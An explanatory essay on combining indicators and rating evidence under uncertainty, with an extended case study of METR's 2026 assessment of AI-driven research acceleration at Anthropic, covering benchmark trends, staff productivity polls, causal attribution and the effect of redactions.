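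The best rule depends on how harmful a missed surge is compared with a false alarm. In 1,000 months, 100 would have a surge. If the regulator acted on any one indicator instead of waiting for two, she would detect about 10 more surges but have about 219 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed surge is at least 23 times as harmful as a false alarm. If she waited for all three instead of two, she would avoid about 24 false alarms but miss 38 more surges, which is worthwhile only if a missed surge is less than about 0.6 times as harmful as a false alarm.

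She can also use different rules for different responses. She might phone the banks if one indicator is high, since that takes little effort, and order them to delay large transfers if two are.

These benefits shrink if the indicators share data. Suppose that in half of all months the three simply repeat one common signal, and in the other half they are independent:

| Raise the alarm if | Surges detected | False alarms in normal months |
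|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator is high | 89.6% | 18.6% |
| At least two are high | 84.8% | 6.4% |
| All three are high | 65.6% | 5.1% |

The strictest rule now detects more surges, but it gives about 50 times as many false alarms. A regulator who assumed that three matching indicators were almost certain to be right would be badly overconfident. If the indicators always repeated the same signal, all three rules would perform exactly as well as a single indicator.

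### One score or several indicators

The regulator could instead average the indicators into one score. An average is good at detecting small changes that affect all the indicators, but it can hide a large change in one of them.

Suppose she rescales each indicator so that its normal value is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, and investigates anything above 2. If all three rise to 1.5, none reaches the threshold. But the average of three unrelated indicators has a standard deviation of only 0.58, so an average of 1.5 is 2.6 standard deviations above normal and triggers an investigation. If instead the victim survey rises to 3 while the others stay at 0, the average is only 1.7 standard deviations above normal, and she would miss what could be a serious new scam that the banks and police haven't noticed yet.

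Correlation also makes the average weaker evidence. If the indicators correlate at 0.5, an average of 1.5 is only 1.8 standard deviations above normal, so the threshold for uncorrelated indicators would cause far too many false alarms.

A composite score is most useful when its parts are noisy measures of the same thing and readers mainly want the trend. Separate indicators are better when the parts measure different harms, such as privacy breaches and deaths, because weighting them requires a moral choice, as it does for safety benchmarks. Publishing both the score and its parts is often the best compromise, as long as someone monitors the parts. But if each part can trigger an alarm on its own, the false alarms add up, as they do under the any-one rule.

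### Reporting evidence and agreement separately

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, often has to summarise sources that no formula can combine. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks IPCC authors to rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and to rate agreement as low, medium or high.

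Two ratings prevent a common mistake, which is to treat agreement as if it were evidence. Claims about AI might be rated like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The best models do better on tests than those of 2023 | Robust | High |
| Progress on tests became roughly twice as fast in 2024 | Medium, because the measures rely on similar kinds of task | High |
| AI greatly increases how much finished software people produce | Medium | Low |
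| Each attempt at AI-assisted fraud has become more harmful | Limited | Low |

Authors can then rate their overall confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement both tend to raise confidence, but there is no fixed rule for choosing the level, so two careful teams could choose different ones. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, as for the last claim, Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend giving only the ratings for evidence and agreement.

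This scale measures confidence, and the IPCC has a separate scale for probability. On that scale, "likely" means a probability of 66% to 100% and "very likely" means 90% to 100%. "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. Even that claim needs some evidence, so authors should not use the phrase when they don't know.

Under the guidance, a statement should also be only as precise as people's knowledge allows. If they know only whether something is rising or falling, they should report the direction. If they know its rough size, they can give an order of magnitude, and with better evidence, a range or a probability. The available evidence on AI harm per use might support a cautious statement about direction, but probably not a figure given to a decimal place.

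Whatever they conclude, authors have to publish what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a "traceable account" of the evidence and how they weighed it. A reader who distrusts one source can then see how much the conclusion depends on it.

### Fixing the rules in advance

All these methods leave room for choices, and people notice flaws more easily in a source whose results they dislike. An AI company may find problems with a benchmark only after its new model does badly on it. A campaigner may prefer whichever incident count rose the most. Both may have good arguments, but they probably wouldn't have looked for them if the results had been different.

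Choosing the highest of several estimates can cause a large error even if every source is unbiased. Suppose an analyst has five estimates whose errors are independent and typically 20%. If she always quotes the highest, her figure will be about 23% too high on average. She could defend her choice each time, and readers who saw only that estimate would have no way to notice the error.

The remedy is to write down the rules before seeing the results. They should cover:

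- the exact target quantity and period
- the sources, and what would disqualify one
- how to weight them and allow for shared errors
- how large a gap has to be before the figures are kept apart
- which combination of indicators triggers which response
- who can change the rules, and where they must record the change

Groups also need a procedure for judgements that no rule can settle. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each member write down their own assessment before discussion starts. If six experts' private estimates of the chance of a surge range from 10% to 70%, reporting only an agreed figure of 40% hides how much they disagree.

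Setting rules in advance doesn't guarantee a reliable result. Zhu registered his analysis before estimating anything, and his rule for choosing the window led to a seven-month period in which the gap between price per token and price per task looked real. The rule prevented him from choosing that window for its result, but the result was still fragile. In the November revision, he overrode the rule after seeing the data and disclosed this.

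Breaking a rule can be the right decision, since nobody can foresee every problem. An analyst who does so should publish the result under both the old and new rules, so that readers can see how much the change matters. Planned changes are easier to handle because analysts can apply both rules for a while, for example when a benchmark saturates or a database changes its definition.

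## A case that combined many sources: METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to find out whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If so, each model could help the company build the next one sooner, and dangerous capabilities could appear with little warning. METR could not answer this from a single dataset, because a company's progress can speed up for many reasons, such as more computing power or better staff.

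METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it within a year.

METR mainly sought to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. This measure excluded progress on open-ended work, such as deciding which research idea to pursue.

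### What METR could see

The newsletter thezvi quotes much of the report, including a list of the data Anthropic provided. METR used these data for different purposes:

| Evidence | What it could help show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | How fast capabilities were rising | Covers mostly tasks with checkable answers |
| Records of computing power used in training | Whether faster growth in computing power explained the rise | Can't identify the cause if it didn't |
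| Headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances | Whether hiring explained the rise | Hard to separate a person's skill from AI's help |
| Lines of code and pull requests | Whether staff were producing more | More code isn't necessarily more research |
| About 15 interviews | What staff thought had changed | Staff disagreed about the causes |
| Internal surveys and polls | How much faster people felt | People often misjudge their own speed |

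The unreleased models were especially useful because an outsider who looked only at public releases would have missed the newest part of the trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

Unreleased models have no release date, so METR placed each one on a timeline by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR didn't request or receive access to these models, so it couldn't rerun the tests and had to rely on Anthropic's scores, even though these models mattered most to the assessment.

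### How much faster

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Since October 2025, the models had gained points at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

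Anthropic had already published lower figures for the speed-up, 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that its own figure of 1.9 was higher than the Haiku one because it included newer, unreleased models. The 1.7 and the 1.9 shouldn't count as two independent findings, because they come from the same index, with a few more models in the second.

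The extra models did help distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single unusually good model. Anthropic had earlier fitted a straight line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and that line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. But Opus 4.7, a less capable model that came out later, was only one point above it. Someone with only those two results could reasonably have called Mythos a one-off jump. Brinsa writes that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible.

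#### What the confidence interval leaves out

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about the index. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

An estimate of how fast a company is improving can depend on an assumption about how far apart tasks are in difficulty. Suppose a company's models gain 20 index points in two years, and then 19 points in one year on much harder tasks. The rate has risen from 10 points a year to 19, or 1.9 times. But the data don't fully determine how far apart the hard tasks are. If they are closer together than the index assumes, the last 19 points might be worth only 11 of the earlier ones, and the speed-up would be 1.1 times. If they are further apart,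 the speed-up could be nearly three times.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is more honest than the interval from the index, but it is harder to check because it rests on judgement and on evidence the public can't see. The METR staff who worked on the project also disagreed among themselves, and the figure of two reflects the view of most of them.

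### What caused it

Based on the computing records, METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from training compute growing faster than before. More computing power may still have contributed a lot to progress in both periods. But if it had grown threefold a year throughout, for example, it couldn't explain why progress was faster in the second period.

Interviews suggested other causes. Brinsa describes one researcher who said that colleagues had often dropped ideas for experiments that needed a day or two of coding, but now tested far more of them with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI.

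METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. It put AI's share at roughly 80%, though this estimate was very uncertain. Nobody ran an experiment in which some of Anthropic's teams worked without AI, so the 80% depends much more than the 1.9 figure on how METR interpreted the records and interviews.

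AI's share of the increase matters because of Anthropic's safety rules. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at which progress is twice as fast. In April, Anthropic had written that its progress was well short of an "AI-attributable doubling". If progress is now 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast, which would be below the threshold if only AI's contribution counts. If progress is actually three times as fast, the same calculation gives 2.6, well above the threshold.

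Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. The evidence is consistent with that view but doesn't confirm it.

### Twelve times as productive, but only twice as fast

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers, which they gave by voting with emoji.

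Even if the answers were accurate, Anthropic's progress wouldn't necessarily be 12 times as fast. Suppose a researcher spends 12 days working on a project and another 12 days waiting for a model to train. If AI makes her 12 times as fast, her own work takes one day, but the project still takes 13 days instead of 24, which is only 1.85 times as fast. Even if her work took no time, the project would take 12 days, which is twice as fast.

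Real teams can do better than this by working on other projects while they wait, but those projects need computing power too. Ten quick experiments can also all fail. Redwood Research guessed that if all research labour at Anthropic were four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, though it thought a fourfold speedup in labour was very unlikely at the time.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cites a rule of thumb that makes it possible to try other numbers. With computing power unchanged, it is

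speed of progress = (speed of labour)^0.55

Labour would have to be about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. If labour were 12 times as fast, progress would be 3.9 times as fast, which is above METR's range. Redwood Research's guess implies a smaller exponent of about 0.4, which would make progress 2.7 times as fast for the same increase in labour speed.

Waiting for computers can therefore explain much of the gap between 12 and two, but perhaps not all. The rest probably comes from exaggeration and from work that people wouldn't have bothered to do without AI. Technical workers surveyed by METR also claimed a much larger gain in speed than in the value of their work.

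### What earlier evidence had suggested

#### A staff survey

METR had criticised Anthropic's use of staff opinions before. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was an internal survey of how staff used the model.

In its May review of that report, METR wrote that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's framing could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample and other sources that could give earlier warning.

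Small samples are a particular problem when everyone gives the reassuring answer. Suppose 20 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't replace a junior researcher. Up to about 14% of the staff could still disagree, since a sample of 20 would miss a group of that size 5% of the time. The employees who disagree might be the ones who had found the best way to use the model.

METR also objected that the report mostly considered full automation, although AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and the lack of public reports of automation rather than on the evidence Anthropic had given. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public.

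#### Eight times as much code

Kwa's note, published in July, tried to work out the speed-up from a single public figure. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In Kwa's simplest model, researchers originally spend half their time on code, and

research output = √(code × other work)

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, each researcher's output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

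Kwa found that, over a wide range, this hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, because two effects roughly cancel out. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, and they would put the time they saved into other work. If it is a good replacement, they would spend more of their day coding, so a smaller increase in coding speed would be enough.

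The model gives implausible results when code is a very poor replacement for other research work. If the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for GitHub developers also applied to code and other research work at Anthropic, Kwa's equations would imply that coding had become about 270 times as fast as before. More plausibly, much of the new code was worth less than the old code.

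Kwa mentions this possibility and also notes that AI tends to write longer code for the same job. His colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI's code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that half of it might have very little value. Those adjustments would reduce the eightfold increase to about 2.7-fold and the gain in research output to 1.6-fold.

Applying the rule of thumb for computing power to these figures gives an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times without the corrections and 1.3 times with them, both within METR's later range. This agreement is useful because counting code and testing models can go wrong in different ways. But the range is wide enough to include very different conclusions, and Anthropic supplied both sets of data. Kwa thought researchers were probably about 2.5 times as productive, and stressed that others at METR disagreed. He also disclosed that Claude had checked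 his maths but no second human had.

#### The August risk report

By August, Anthropic was saying in a public report that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR later read a private version of the report. Brinsa describes that version's central estimate of the speed-up as just below two, and more likely too high than too low, although Anthropic also wrote that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

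The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the margin of error, so "about two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

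#### How much of the research Claude leads

In September, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

This seems to conflict with what METR heard in interviews, that AI mostly assisted researchers and contributed little on its own. The word "led" may explain the difference, since a researcher who checks and redirects Claude's work could describe the same project as led by Claude or as assisted by it.

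The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure speed either. Suppose 26% of the work used to take 26 days out of 100 and now takes no time. If nothing else changes, the whole takes 74 days, so progress is 1.35 times as fast. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, AI would also have to speed up the rest of the work.

thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd adds that this agrees with other methods. However, the result depends a lot on the assumed curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 50% in about February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches it in October 2026. The agreement with other methods is also weaker than it appears if they use Anthropic's data too.

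### Evidence for a smaller speed-up

The Epoch index of the best public models has risen fairly steadily since 2024, at 14 to 15 points a year. If AI had doubled the pace of research throughout the industry, the index should have started rising faster. But METR's figure covers only one company and includes models the public can't use. Released models may show the same acceleration later.

Anthropic could also have been catching up. If the best models improve by 15 points a year, a company that starts 10 points behind and draws level within a year gains 25 points. That looks like a large acceleration if the company had previously improved at the same rate as the others. Some of the gain might come from methods its competitors had already shown to work. METR listed a related concern, that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress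 look fast by comparison.

In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had looked for acceleration across the industry by fitting straight and curved trends to four measures of capability and checking which predicted unseen data best. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, so the result supports the claim that progress can speed up suddenly more than the claim that AI researchers were causing it to.

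Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September. He saw no clear improvement in how well models did on OpenAI's real research tasks, which is a useful counterweight to scores on tidy benchmarks. But his evidence concerns a different company, and a model that fails to complete a research task alone can still save a researcher hours on parts of it. METR found that most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from this kind of help. Naam's evidence would be a stronger objection to the claim that AI will soon do research without people.

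In August, METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush published a note on METR's site that used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to investigate whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. These records are closer to useful research than benchmark scores are, and outsiders can check them. They are less helpful for assessing a company like Anthropic, which has good reason to keep its best algorithms secret.

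#### Would the acceleration feed itself?

A company that doubles its speed once won't necessarily double it again. Parker Whitfill and Cunningham discussed this in July, in a note on a paper that models whether feedback between AI and AI research could sustain itself. Continued acceleration depends on whether each improvement speeds up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one.

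Suppose each step in capability takes 50% more research than the previous one. If a step makes research 30% faster, the next one takes 1.5/1.3, or about 1.15, times as long, and progress slows down. If it makes research 70% faster, the next one takes only about 0.88 times as long, and progress keeps accelerating. Companies in these two situations could look the same at first, because both do research faster than they did before using AI.

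METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It took this as a sign that even faster acceleration was a significant risk. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived, so it wasn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

METR also listed reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen again recently, further automation could speed up progress, and the index had sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. The central estimate could therefore be too high or too low, but METR gave no numbers that would justify changing it.

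### How independent the evidence was

METR used many kinds of data, but Anthropic supplied nearly all of it. Anthropic also decided which information was too sensitive to share, although METR got most of what it requested. The interviews covered an agreed range of topics and excluded the most sensitive ones. METR had frequent discussions with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR thought these two researchers knew more about measuring the speed-up than anyone else at Anthropic. Working with them probably prevented many mistakes, but it could also have led METR to adopt their assumptions.

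The sources still provided some protection against error. A mistake in the benchmark scores wouldn't have changed the computing records, and staff had no obvious reason to falsely report a surge in hiring. But employees who had seen charts of the index before their interviews may have reported faster progress as a result. The interviews and the index would then agree partly because the index had influenced the interviews.

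Anthropic had mixed incentives before its stock-market listing in November, because fast progress could attract investors but an admission that AI was building AI could also attract regulators. METR didn't accept payment for its work, though AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the result wasn't one it had set out to confirm.

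For readers outside Anthropic, the redactions are a larger problem. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on missing evidence. It warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. This concern is reasonable, especially if one believes METR's findings, but withholding the details keeps the best evidence of the danger from those who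 most need to judge it. McCandlish's agreement adds little independent support, since he knows the same internal data.

Other reviews of Anthropic had different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they also had less confidential information to disclose. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a later agreement that gave six METR employees company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, with redactions only for limited categories such as customer data and some details of model design. McCandlish described the acceleration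 assessment as separate from that arrangement.

The reaction to METR's report was mixed even among people who expect rapid progress. The blog thezvi called the result unsurprising but said it had led many others to expect powerful AI sooner. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, emphasised that the acceleration was visible only when the unreleased models were included. The 1.9 figure is therefore hard to check for now, but if Anthropic releases those models or close relatives of them, outside testers could run the same benchmarks and see whether they get similar scores.

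McCandlish also promised a report of Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, including how the company compares with its safety thresholds. If that report gives another figure near two, it will mostly confirm that Anthropic and METR interpret the same data the same way. An equally detailed assessment of another developer, using that developer's data, would better test whether AI is speeding up AI research in general.
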